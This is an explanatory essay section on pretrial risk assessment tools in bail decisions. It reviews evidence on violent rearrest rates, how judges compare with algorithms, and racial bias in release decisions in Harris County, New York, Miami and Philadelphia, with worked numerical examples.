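Violent rearrest is the outcome judges fear most, but it is rare, which limits how useful any forecast can be. Researchers tested the PSA on more than 60,000 cases in Harris County, Texas, from July 2017 to December 2019. According to a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 10.2 percent of people flagged for violence had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.6 percent of those not flagged.

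Of 1,000 flagged people who behave as these did, about 102 will have a new violent arrest and 898 will not. A court that jailed all 1,000 would detain almost nine people who would have had no such arrest for each one who would.

The flag also misses most of the people who are later arrested for violence. Suppose it picks out 100 of every 1,000 defendants. At the Harris County rates, about 10 of those 100 would have a new violent arrest, and so would about 32 of the 900 without a flag. About three-quarters of the people arrested for violence would come from the unflagged group, because it is so much larger.

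Several critics wrote in *The New York Times* in 2019 that a tool built for the greatest possible accuracy would predict that nobody will be violent. This holds in the same example, where a forecast of "no" for all 1,000 people would be right about 957 times, and the flag, read as a yes-or-no forecast, would be right about 878 times. But this measure treats jailing a harmless person and failing to stop an assault as equal mistakes, which hardly anyone believes. People take precautions against grave harms that are much less than 50 percent likely. Still, "high risk" in this example means a chance of about one in ten, and a judge who hears the phrase may imagine something much higher.

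The chance was different in Kentucky, New Jersey and Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, according to figures collected in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* (2019).

| Place and period | New violent arrest or charge among flagged people released | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Harris County, 2017–2019 | 10.2% | 3.6% of people without the flag |
| Kentucky, 2013–2014 | 3% | 1% of all defendants released |
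| Cook County, 2017–2018 | about 1% | about 0.5% of people without the flag |
| New Jersey, 2018 | 14% of the highest risk category | – |

Where a comparison exists, flagged people had two to three times the rate of violence of the others, so the flag seems to carry roughly similar information from place to place. But a flagged person's actual chance of violence varied about fourteenfold, from one in 100 to one in seven, and a judge who sees only the flag can't tell where in that range the person falls. Kentucky's training materials once put flagged people at 17 times the usual risk of violence, which the court system called a mistake when The Appeal asked about it.

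The Cook County figures are the most quoted, usually as proof that 99 percent of "high risk" defendants are harmless, but they cover only people whom judges chose to release, often with monitoring. This is the selective labels problem again. More than half of the county's high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and most of the others had to post at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring. The rate of new violent charges was also very low among defendants not rated high risk, so the county may have counted violent charges more narrowly than Harris County did, or followed people for less time. A New Jersey court official attributed some of the differences between jurisdictions to release rates, since a state that frees nearly everyone also frees its riskiest defendants. Release rates can't be the whole explanation, because Kentucky released a smaller share of defendants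 than Cook County (69 percent compared with 84 percent) but had a higher rate of violence among those flagged.

### Scores that outlive the conditions they describe

A separate problem is that only 24 percent of people released in Cook County with the highest new-arrest score faced new charges, compared with 55 percent in the data used to develop the PSA.

Logan Koepke and David Robinson, who study technology and civil rights, expect such errors wherever courts reform, because researchers build scores from cases decided under the old system. Koepke calls these outdated estimates "zombie predictions." They exaggerate the danger of release more as a county's reforms work better. For example, text message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as 25 percent. If 20 of every 100 people with a certain score used to miss court, reminders could bring that down to 15. The points in the table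 would stay the same, so the court would still treat these people as a 20 percent risk. If the local rule calls for supervision above 18 percent, the county would supervise people whose risk is now below that threshold.

How serious this is depends on whom the reform helps. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by a quarter, the ranking of defendants stays the same and the county only needs to update the percentages. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, told The Appeal that he recommends regular updates of this kind, but that many places lack the data and few judges know how often defendants in their own courts fail to appear. If reminders help forgetful people but not people who are avoiding court, the ranking changes too, and somebody has to rebuild the score. Reform can also make scores understate risk. When a court begins to release people whom judges used to detain for reasons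 missing from the records, those people may be riskier than their scores suggest.

### The reply about judges

Supporters answer that most of these difficulties also exist without a score. Violence is just as rare when a judge predicts it from a police report, so a judge who jails the people who seem most dangerous will also be wrong about most of them. Judges' predictions leave no error rate to publish, whereas researchers could calculate the nine-in-ten figure for Harris County because the county used a tool they could test. Judges also learned what they know about defendants before the reminders began.

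In *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, a Law360 response to the *Times* article, supporters wrote that some surveyed judges were uneasy with the tools but few had suggested another way to end mass pretrial jailing, although civil rights groups had suggested one a year earlier. The supporters' better point is that money bail was already holding people who posed no particular danger, and that a forecast can reveal this. Mayson agrees that honest percentages could help people see how small most defendants' risk is and give judges political cover to release them.

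For that to happen, judges must see the percentages. Barabas and colleagues warn that labels such as "high risk" hide the uncertainty and can lead judges to overestimate the risk of violence. In Cook County, nearly all defendants with that label went to jail after the hearing, at least until they could pay bail, and about a third were held without bail. The county chooses whether judges see that label or a printout reading "about 90 percent of people like this have no violent arrest," which would convey the same forecast.

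### The view that policy matters more

Some people think both sides of the debate over risk scores pay too much attention to prediction. A score has no effect until someone decides how much risk justifies jail, what happens to a person when nobody objects, and who makes the final decision. In their view, these policy choices determine most of the result.

Given the Harris County numbers, jailing anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of a violent arrest would detain everyone with the flag, while a 20 percent threshold would detain no one on the basis of the flag. Mayson proposes choosing the threshold by a parity principle, under which a court may jail an accused person for dangerousness only if the same danger would justify jailing someone not accused of anything. Hardly anyone would lock up a member of the public over a 10 percent chance of a violent arrest, so the principle would forbid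 detention based on the flag alone. She told The Intercept that scores are useful for setting policy for large groups, such as deciding which kinds of defendants can go home without seeing a judge, but can't identify enough risk in one person to justify preventive detention.

Default release rules may matter even more. In April 2019 the Dallas County district attorney announced a presumption that people charged with misdemeanors and low-level felonies would be released without conditions. Scores would be used only for those whom prosecutors thought dangerous or unlikely to return to court, so most defendants would never need one.

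The Kentucky man who later missed court was a 29-year-old fast-food worker when he first entered the system, accused of burglary. His score put him at moderate risk, which under local practice led to cash bail, and a judge set the amount at $15,000. He stayed in jail for six months and pleaded guilty. Another county's rule might have sent a man with the same rating home with a reminder, and the score had nothing to do with the bail amount, although an opponent of scores would blame the rating.

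Robinson and Koepke (2021) write that places have powerful policy tools whether or not they use scores. The Pretrial Justice Institute reached a similar view from experience, attributing the successes it saw to a commitment to reducing jail populations and an openness to change. A court can accept either view and still use its score.

The policy view can be taken too far, because scores can still affect who is jailed. A county can decide to jail 15 percent of defendants instead of 30 percent, but somebody must still choose the 15 percent. If a score ranks people better than judges do, using it will mean fewer missed hearings and less crime with the same number of people in jail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor who has studied Kentucky's reforms, doubts that either approach will be easy, telling The Intercept that there is "probably not a lot of low-hanging fruit" for reducing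 detention without increasing crime.

### Risk is different from response to bail

Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score cannot settle the decision because it estimates only what will happen if the court releases someone without requiring money. A judge choosing between that and cash bail also needs to know what will happen under cash bail.

Defendants can be sorted into four types by whether they would be rearrested if released on recognizance and if given cash bail. A "safe" defendant would not be rearrested in either case. A "preventable" one would be rearrested only if released on recognizance, a "hopeless" one in both cases, and a "backlash" one only because of cash bail. Rearrest is still possible after a cash bail order because many people pay and leave, and others get out when a later hearing changes the order. Days in jail may also cause someone to lose a job or a home and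 make a later arrest more likely.

Here are two invented groups of 100 defendants, all with the same risk score.

| Type | Released on recognizance | Given cash bail | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest | 65 | 60 |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest | 5 | 10 |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest | 25 | 5 |
| Hopeless | Arrest | Arrest | 5 | 25 |
| **Arrests if the court releases all 100** | | | **30** | **30** |
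| **Arrests if all 100 get cash bail** | | | **10** | **35** |

Two groups of defendants could both have a perfectly accurate risk score of 30 percent, even though cash bail would prevent 20 arrests in group A and cause five extra in group B. A county that imposes cash bail on everyone above a cutoff assumes, usually without noticing, that people with equal scores respond to it in the same way.

The researchers' alternative, the triage score, combines the chances of each type with a weight for the harm of each result. Suppose a new arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and each cash bail order counts as 0.1. For group A, release produces 30 units, while cash bail produces 20, 10 from the orders and 10 from arrests, so cash bail looks better. For group B, cash bail produces 45 units and release 30, so release is better. Now suppose the county also counts 0.2 units for each person it burdens with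 cash bail who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Group A has 70 such people, the safe and backlash types together, so the total for cash bail rises by 14 to 34. This change in the county's values makes release the better choice for group A as well, even though the forecasts are the same.

No one can observe a person's type, because each defendant gets one decision and the outcome under the other decision never happens. Even a good study could learn only the bottom two rows of the table. Group A's totals of 30 and 10 would also fit a mix of 70 safe, 0 backlash, 20 preventable and 10 hopeless. Imai and colleagues get around this by assuming, as in the example, that the value of what happened and the regret over what might have happened add up. The average cost then depends only on how often arrests occur under each decision. With just two options, they note, regret can be rewritten as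 an ordinary cost, so the main gain in that case is that the county must look at arrests under cash bail.

They offer a method for judging decisions but have not built a triage score for any court. When they applied it to data from their Utah trial, their conclusion about whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how they weighted the possible harms.

The argument weakens the case for acting on high scores more than the case for acting on low ones. If only 3 of 100 people with low scores would be arrested again after release, cash bail can keep at most three of them from being arrested. A low score is therefore a fairly direct reason to release someone. A high score shows only that there may be something to prevent, and the court still has to find out whether cash bail, jail, supervision or a text reminder would prevent it.

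### Where the positions part

The two sides disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Supporters compare a judge who has a score with one who doesn't, and Mayson largely does too. Civil rights groups compare courts that use scores with courts that release most people and hold full hearings for the rest. A score could improve on the decisions of New York's judges and still be worse than that alternative.

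Several other disagreements are about facts:

- Supporters and Mayson believe that judges forecast badly and that formulas usually do better. If judges know things that make up for their errors, much of the case for scores disappears.
- Supporters of the claim about bias expect judges to be an important source of the racial gap in detention. If most of the gap comes from arrests, charges and criminal records, correcting judges will leave most of it in place.
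- Opponents hold that police and court records distort scores beyond repair. Mayson replies that judges use the same records, so the test is whether scores carry over more of the distortion than judges do, or less.
- Everyone's predictions about real courts depend on what judges do with advice. Supporters need judges to follow it at least when it favors release, while Mayson worries that judges will add their own biases to those in the score.
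- If prediction drives results, detention should fall after courts adopt scores, even when little else changes. If policy drives them, it should fall where courts change their defaults and bail rules, with or without a score, and drift back where they change nothing else.

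## Do judges misjudge risk, and do scores do better?

The claim about detention depends on scores forecasting better than judges. The New York simulation suggests that they can, but it covers one city, and no court used its algorithm. Since then, researchers have looked for mistakes by individual judges and compared judges with a tool whose scores the judges could already see.

Studies make three different comparisons, so their results are easy to misread. Some compare a research algorithm with judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. If the algorithm does better, court records contain information that judges use badly, but a county's own tool may not capture it. Other studies compare a deployed tool with judges to learn what would happen if a court followed the tool in every case. A third group compares judges who have a tool with judges who don't, which is the change a county makes when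 it adopts one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research from several fields, that a tool can outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

### How well the tools predict

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, which measures how well the tool ranks people by risk. Suppose a court releases five people. Ana and Ben, who scored 5 and 2, miss court. Carl, Dee and Ed, who scored 4, 2 and 1, appear. There are six ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who appeared, and the tool ranks a pair correctly if the person who missed court has the higher score. Ana outscores all three who appeared. Ben outscores Ed, ties with Dee and scores lower than Carl. If a tie counts as half, the tool ranks 4.5 of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

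Tools in use do somewhat worse than this. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Desmarais and co-authors (2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. In Fulton County, Georgia, DeMichele and colleagues found AUCs of 0.62 to 0.65 for the PSA.

If a judge had to jail one of two defendants and knew that exactly one would miss court, choosing the one with the higher score would be right 65 times in 100 with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 50 for a coin toss. But real judges don't know that exactly one will miss court. If 15 percent of defendants do, about what Kleinberg and colleagues saw in New York, only 255 of 1,000 random pairs will contain exactly one such person. In most of the others, both people will appear. The tool would pick the right person in about 166 of those 255 pairs and a coin toss in about 128, so the tool would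 improve the choice in roughly 38 of 1,000 pairs. This edge is small in any one case, but it adds up over thousands of cases and is larger when the two scores are far apart.

A modest AUC can still be enough to beat judges. The New York research algorithm's AUC of 0.707 falls within the range for deployed tools, and it outperformed the judges because they ranked defendants so poorly. (AUCs from different places are only roughly comparable, since ranking is easier where defendants differ more in risk.)

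Researchers can calculate the AUC only for people whom judges released. It also doesn't measure whether the predicted percentages match actual outcomes, so a tool that doubled everyone's estimated risk would have the same AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies check whether the percentages are accurate.

Most deployed tools are simple points tables. More advanced methods might help, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence as mixed. Machine learning helps most with data that has many complicated patterns, such as images or speech, but a court file typically contains only a few facts, such as age, charges and past convictions.

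### Why laboratory tests disagree

Dressel and Farid (2018) and Lin and colleagues (2020) compared laypeople with algorithms by giving both the same facts. Their results differ mostly because the experiments were designed differently.

Dressel and Farid told participants after each prediction whether it was right. If a participant starts by guessing that 40 of every 100 defendants will miss court when only 15 do, a few dozen corrections will bring the guesses down and show the participant which facts matter. Bail judges don't get this training, because a missed hearing may come weeks later and in front of a different judge, and nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done if released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants were considerably less accurate without immediate feedback, both in Lin and colleagues' experiments and in a separate one by Biswas and colleagues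 (2020).

The experiments also gave participants descriptions that each listed the same few relevant facts, while a judge may have to pick those facts out of police reports and victims' statements. Goel and colleagues (2021) call predictions made from such descriptions "boosted." The descriptions remove distractions, but they also remove anything useful that a judge might learn in the courtroom. The experiments therefore can't show whether the extra detail helps real judges more than it distracts them, so researchers need to study real decisions to find out.

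### Mistakes that a judge's values can't explain

It is hard to tell from real decisions whether a judge made a mistake or has different values. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that separates the two without requiring researchers to know the judge's values.

The test assumes that each judge has a threshold of acceptable risk. A lenient judge might release anyone with less than a 60 percent chance of missing court, while a strict judge might set the limit at 20 percent. A judge who assesses risk correctly should release everyone below the threshold and jail everyone above it, so no group of released defendants should miss court more often than a group of jailed defendants would have. This holds even if the judge learns things in the courtroom that aren't in the records, because accurate extra information would also help put people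 on the correct side of the threshold.

In an invented example, a judge sees two groups of 100 defendants. The judge releases 50 people from the high-risk group, and 20 of them, or 40 percent, miss court. The judge releases 80 people from the low-risk group, and 8 miss court. Nobody knows how many of the 20 people jailed from the low-risk group would have missed court, but the most lenient judges' results set an upper limit. Those judges released 97 of every 100 similar defendants, and 11 of those 97 missed court. Even if the other three would all have missed court, the total would be 14 in 100. The first judge's releases account for 8 of those 14, so at most 6 of the 20 jailed people, or 30 percent, would have missed court. The judge therefore released people with a 40 percent risk and jailed people whose risk was 30 percent or less, which no single risk threshold can justify.

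The judge could still defend these decisions by using different thresholds for different kinds of people. If a judge's values can vary with every fact about a defendant, those values can justify any pattern of decisions, and Rambachan shows that no test can then detect a mistake. The test therefore needs an assumption about which facts affect the judge's values and which matter only as signs of risk. Rambachan tried four versions of this assumption on the New York records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. The results below, from the 2022 working paper, cover the 25 judges with the most cases.

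| Facts that may change a judge's threshold | Judges who failed the test | Judges who failed, after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because a researcher who tests 25 judges will probably find a few apparent mistakes by chance. The often-quoted estimate that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes comes from the lowest figure in the last column, which represents five of the 25 busiest judges. It is a minimum for that group because a judge can also pass the test when the data are too limited to prove a mistake.

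The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. These judges treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Most of the clearest mistakes also involved Black defendants, which means that judges sorted Black defendants by risk especially badly, but not necessarily that they jailed too many Black defendants.

One weakness of the test is its assumption that unrecorded facts can affect how a judge estimates risk but not how the judge weighs it. A judge who knowingly releases a risky parent for the sake of the children could fail the test without misjudging the risk. Money bail could also distort the results, since a judge may intend to release someone who then can't pay. Rambachan checked this with a version of the test that accounted for judges' predictions of who could pay, and at least 32 percent of the judges failed.

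### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Rambachan simulated letting an algorithm make all the decisions of the judges who failed the test. The result depended on how much harm the simulation assigned to jailing someone who would have come to court, compared with releasing someone who would miss it.

The algorithm did better than the judges for most weightings of unnecessary detentions against missed court dates. But when an unnecessary detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a missed court date, it did no better or did worse. In some versions of the simulation, replacing the judges completely made results up to 25 percent worse. These comparisons assume the worst the data allow about how people with unknown outcomes would have behaved, so the actual results of switching could be better.

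Replacing the judges with an algorithm only for the safest and riskiest defendants never did worse than leaving every decision to them, and it did up to 20 percent better. Rambachan found no clear mistakes by these judges in the middle of the risk range, where they may have used real information from the courtroom that the algorithm lacked. That information is lost when the algorithm makes those decisions. A court that wants to correct judges' mistakes therefore has a stronger case for using a score to decide only the extremes than for using it to decide everything.

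### Judges against a tool in daily use

The research algorithms in New York were never tested under the constraints of a working court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a tool used in court, with records from a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city where judges have received scores since the mid-2000s. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges can also order detention outright when no conditions would keep the public safe.

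The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the interviews that the tool required. The tool was a points table like the PSA, but the city had tested it on local defendants. It also used more facts than the PSA, including age at first arrest and whether the person was on probation or parole. It recommended release in 84 percent of cases, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person, and detention in the rest. It never recommended money bail, but judges set it in 47 percent of cases.

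Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. Twelve percent of defendants recommended for release stayed in jail, and 54 percent of those recommended for detention went free. The researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so judges may not have intended some of these overrides.

A judge may override a tool because they prefer to release more or fewer people in general, or because they judge who is risky differently. To isolate the second reason, the study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers estimated what the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, would have been if the 80 percent with the lowest scores had been released. A judge who ranked defendants as the tool did would match that rate, so a judge with a higher rate must have ranked them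 worse.

Judges had jailed some of the low scorers, so the records don't show how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this using the rotation of judges, which assigned cases largely by chance. They compared misconduct among low scorers released by strict judges and by lenient ones, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released every low scorer.

By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. For the judges who did worse, defendants' misconduct rate was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool at the same release rate. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The abstract of the published version, by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies*, has the same 90 and 10 percent figures.

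Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less secure than the comparison with the tool. When the researchers varied their methods, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 85 and 98 percent, but the share who did worse than chance ranged from 41 to 92 percent. The share who did worse than chance fell to 8 percent when the researchers counted only people released without money bail, though the tool still beat nearly all the judges. The worse-than-random result may therefore be largely due to judges misjudging what defendants could pay. If so, the city could fix much of the problem by changing its bail rules, as people who think policy matters more than prediction would expect.

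Even the comparison with the tool depends on the trend that the researchers extended. Without assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from zero to 98 percent. Random assignment makes the trend believable, but most of the precision in the 90 percent figure comes from that trend.

The researchers estimate that if everyone had been released, 14.7 percent would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with 15.9 percent of the people whom judges did release. This implies a rate of only about 9 percent among the people who were detained. Releasing everyone would still have led to more missed hearings and arrests in total, because more people would have been free. Of every 100 defendants, 83 were released, and about 13 of them missed court or had a new arrest. If all 100 had been released, the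 number would have been nearly 15. Releasing everyone would therefore not meet the supporters' standard of more release without more crime or missed hearings, although some people would accept the increase in exchange for less detention.

All these judges had the tool's advice when they made their decisions. The study shows that most of them would have done better by following the tool's ranking, but it doesn't show how they would have done without a tool. The finding may also not apply to other tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's recommendations alone led to more mistakes in Dane County than judges made on their own.

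### What the better judges used

Courts would benefit from knowing what the successful judges were doing. Angelova and colleagues classified judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the tool, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes more judges than the 10 percent who beat the tool.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to almost every fact in the records. For example, both were about 14 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not.

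The researchers then built a model of each group's usual decisions from the recorded facts and compared the judges with it. The table breaks down the difference, in percentage points, between misconduct rates under the judges' decisions and under the tool's. A negative number means the judges did better.

| Judges | Total difference from the tool | Part due to recorded facts | Part due to everything else |
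|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill | −1.5 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Low-skill | +3.5 | +0.4 | +3.1 |

High-skill and low-skill judges both handled recorded facts slightly worse than the tool did. They differed in how they used other information. Departing from their usual pattern improved high-skill judges' decisions and worsened low-skill judges' decisions. In New York, by contrast, a model of judges' usual decisions outperformed the judges themselves. The researchers can't completely separate how judges use recorded facts from how they use other information, because some of what a judge notices in court is related to facts in the records.

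In a later version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at this extra information. They found that low-skill judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which were weak predictors of risk, and too little on aggravating factors that predicted misconduct. Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered drug treatment or counseling. In a survey, high-skill judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while low-skill judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

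Low-skill judges also reacted to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little.

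The low-skill judges do not appear to have given up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. The researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same estimated chance of misconduct, and judges who predicted misconduct better tended to have smaller gaps between the two groups. The tool left a substantial gap, and about a third of the judges had a smaller one.

Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges this estimate is imprecise. A city would have trouble choosing in advance which judges should be free to override the tool, though it could track their results and decide later.

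### How far judges agree with one another

A court could also improve its decisions by making judges more consistent, if it knew how they decide. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (August 2026), researchers at Duke and Sungkyunkwan universities tested whether short rules could reproduce bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. They studied about 22,000 cases from 2020 to 2025, mostly involving more serious misdemeanors. The 21 magistrates in these cases chose between release on recognizance and cash bail after a hearing, and granted release on recognizance 17.5 percent of the time.

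For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that predicted the magistrate's choices nearly as well as the best such tree. In about 18 percent of cases, none of these trees predicted the magistrate's decision correctly. The researchers removed those cases and fitted a new tree to the rest, with at most five questions on any path. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

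These figures overstate how predictable magistrates are, because the researchers had already removed the cases that didn't fit. A tree that matches 85 percent of the remaining 82 percent matches only about 70 percent of all decisions. That is still a lot for a handful of questions, and it agrees with older work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with only two factors best fit the bail decisions of most participants.

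The Harris County researchers read the files for 100 of the removed cases and found an explanation for each. Some had errors on the form, and others involved charges in another county. In the rest, magistrates had responded to details that weren't in the database, which a formula would miss. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but the magistrate set cash bail only for the one who had injured his wife much more seriously. Overrides based on such details could be the useful kind that Angelova and colleagues saw among high-skill judges. The Harris County study can't confirm this because it doesn't track what defendants did after release.

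The rules also differed from one magistrate to another. Age mattered for all 21, but in different ways. When the researchers applied their models of two magistrates to the same cases, the models predicted opposite decisions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. The researchers also compared actual decisions in pairs of similar cases. The same magistrate decided both cases the same way about 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time.

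Magistrates refused release on recognizance in 82.5 percent of cases, so any two decisions picked at random would match about 71 percent of the time. That is a better benchmark for the 55 percent agreement on similar cases than random guessing, which the researchers say it is close to. The lower agreement on similar cases probably means that some magistrates were much stricter than others, though the way the researchers sampled cases may also have affected it. If the magistrates differed only in strictness, they might all rank defendants correctly by risk and disagree only about how much risk to accept. Strictness less easily explains why magistrates treated young defendants in opposite ways, but without records of what happened after release, nobody can tell which magistrates were right about them.

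## How much of the racial gap comes from judges?

Judges can misjudge risk badly while treating Black and white defendants the same, so the mistakes that researchers found in New York don't establish the claim about bias. To establish it, researchers have to measure how much of the racial gap in detention comes from judges.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 New York City cases decided by 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. Before trial, 76.7 percent of white defendants were released, compared with 69.5 percent of Black defendants. (The study counts Hispanic people as white or Black according to their recorded race.) But 33.2 percent of the released Black defendants missed court or were arrested again, compared with 26.6 percent of the released white defendants, so some of the raw gap in release rates may reflect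 differences in risk.

Comparing defendants in the same courtroom and period, with similar charges and records, reduces the gap from 7.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The remaining gap overstates discrimination by judges if they noticed real signs of risk that the records leave out. It could also be too low, because the comparison misses discrimination through the recorded facts themselves. For example, if judges are needlessly harsh about a charge that police bring mostly against Black people, comparing only people who face that charge hides the harm.

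### Why averages mislead

Another test, which compares new arrests among the people judges released, can give the wrong answer about bias. It assumes that if judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release will be unusually safe. That assumption fails for the following two invented groups of 100 defendants.

| Chance of a new arrest if released | White defendants | Black defendants |
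|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |

Suppose a judge releases white defendants whose risk of a new arrest is 40 percent or less, but Black defendants only if their risk is 20 percent or less. Under this rule, the judge jails 20 Black defendants who would have been released if they were white. Of the 80 white defendants released, 12 (15 percent) are arrested again, compared with 9 of the 50 Black defendants released (18 percent). Comparing only these averages would wrongly suggest that the judge is too lenient toward Black defendants.

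The gap in release rates can also be misleading. A judge who applied the 40 percent limit to everyone would release 80 white and 70 Black defendants, a ten-point gap without a double standard.

The double standard is visible only among the riskiest people the judge was willing to release, who had a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if they were white and a 20 percent chance if they were Black. If the judge held everyone to one standard, those chances should be the same. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing people at this margin decades ago.

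Court records don't identify the marginal defendants, but researchers can estimate their rearrest rate by comparing judges. Suppose a stricter judge is randomly assigned similar defendants and releases 70 of 100 white defendants, with 8 new arrests. The first judge released ten more white defendants, with four more new arrests, so the rearrest rate for those ten marginal defendants was 40 percent. If the stricter judge released 40 of 100 Black defendants, with 7 new arrests, then the first judge released ten more, with two more new arrests, a rate of 20 percent.

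### Miami and Philadelphia

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, applied this test to 162,836 cases from Philadelphia and 93,417 from Miami-Dade County, all from 2006 to 2014. Philadelphia had seven full-time bail judges who worked rotating shifts. In Miami, 170 trial judges took turns handling weekend hearings. The researchers used only those hearings because weekday assignments were not close enough to random.

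Among defendants on the borderline between release and detention, release raised the chance of a new arrest by 23.6 percentage points for white defendants and 1.4 points for Black defendants. This 22.2-point difference suggests that judges held Black defendants to a much stricter standard. Weighting every judge equally gives a difference of 23.1 points. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, because released Black defendants had a new arrest slightly more often than released white defendants.

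The direction of this result is more certain than its size. With a p-value of 0.027, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 42 percentage points. The rate of 1.4 percent for marginal Black defendants is also strangely low, given that 17.8 percent of all defendants had a new arrest. If judges released the safest people first, the last ones released should be riskier than the others. Arnold and colleagues conclude that judges made large errors about Black defendants, agreeing with each other on releasing some risky people while disagreeing about safer ones.

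The test cannot distinguish hostility from error, because a judge who dislikes releasing Black defendants and one who overestimates their risk make the same decisions. The researchers think error is more likely, specifically a stereotype that exaggerates a small real difference. Black defendants were about 1.1 times as likely as white defendants to be in the riskiest quarter by predicted risk, and 1.2 times as likely to be in the riskiest 5 percent. A judge who thinks of these highest-risk defendants as typical of Black defendants will overestimate the risk of the whole group.

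The exaggeration would not have to be large. If judges had used the same cutoff for everyone and assessed risk correctly, they would have released 70.8 percent of Black defendants instead of 68.8 percent. They would have released 68.8 percent if they believed the average risk of Black defendants was 28.8 percent when it was really 23.5 percent. This calculation shows only that a stereotype could explain the gap.

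Three other findings fit the same explanation. Black and white judges showed similar bias, which most theories of racial hostility would not predict. The researchers found no bias against Hispanic defendants, whose predicted risks closely resembled those of white defendants, though they had to identify many Hispanic defendants by surname. Bias also seemed concentrated among judges with little bail experience. The difference at the margin was 48.7 points for the less experienced Miami judges, who averaged 2.5 years of bail experience. Neither the more experienced Miami judges nor Philadelphia's full-time judges showed statistically significant bias. But the estimates are so imprecise that the differences between these groups could be due to chance.

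If the stereotype explanation is right, it strengthens the case for risk scores, because an accurate forecast can correct a judge's mistaken estimate of risk. Arnold and colleagues suggest that scores may help for this reason, and that training and feedback for judges may help too.

### Measuring the gap in New York

The whole racial gap in detention in Miami and Philadelphia was only 2.4 percentage points, so the 22-point difference at the margin doesn't mean that judges released Black defendants 22 points less often. Researchers can use the marginal test to detect a double standard, but not to measure how many people are in jail because of it.

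For New York, Arnold and colleagues therefore asked how much more often judges released white defendants than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The selective labels problem rules out comparing these defendants directly, but the researchers needed only the share of defendants of each race who would miss court or be arrested again if everyone were released.

They estimated these averages separately for each race, much as Angelova and colleagues did for low scorers, by extending the trend in misconduct across stricter and more lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The averages were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

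Combining these averages with the release and misconduct rates in the records gives the following picture of every 100 defendants of each race.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would return to court without a new arrest | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Number of these who went free | 56.3 (86%) | 46.4 (82%) |
| Would miss court or have a new arrest | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Number of these who went free | 20.4 (59%) | 23.1 (53%) |

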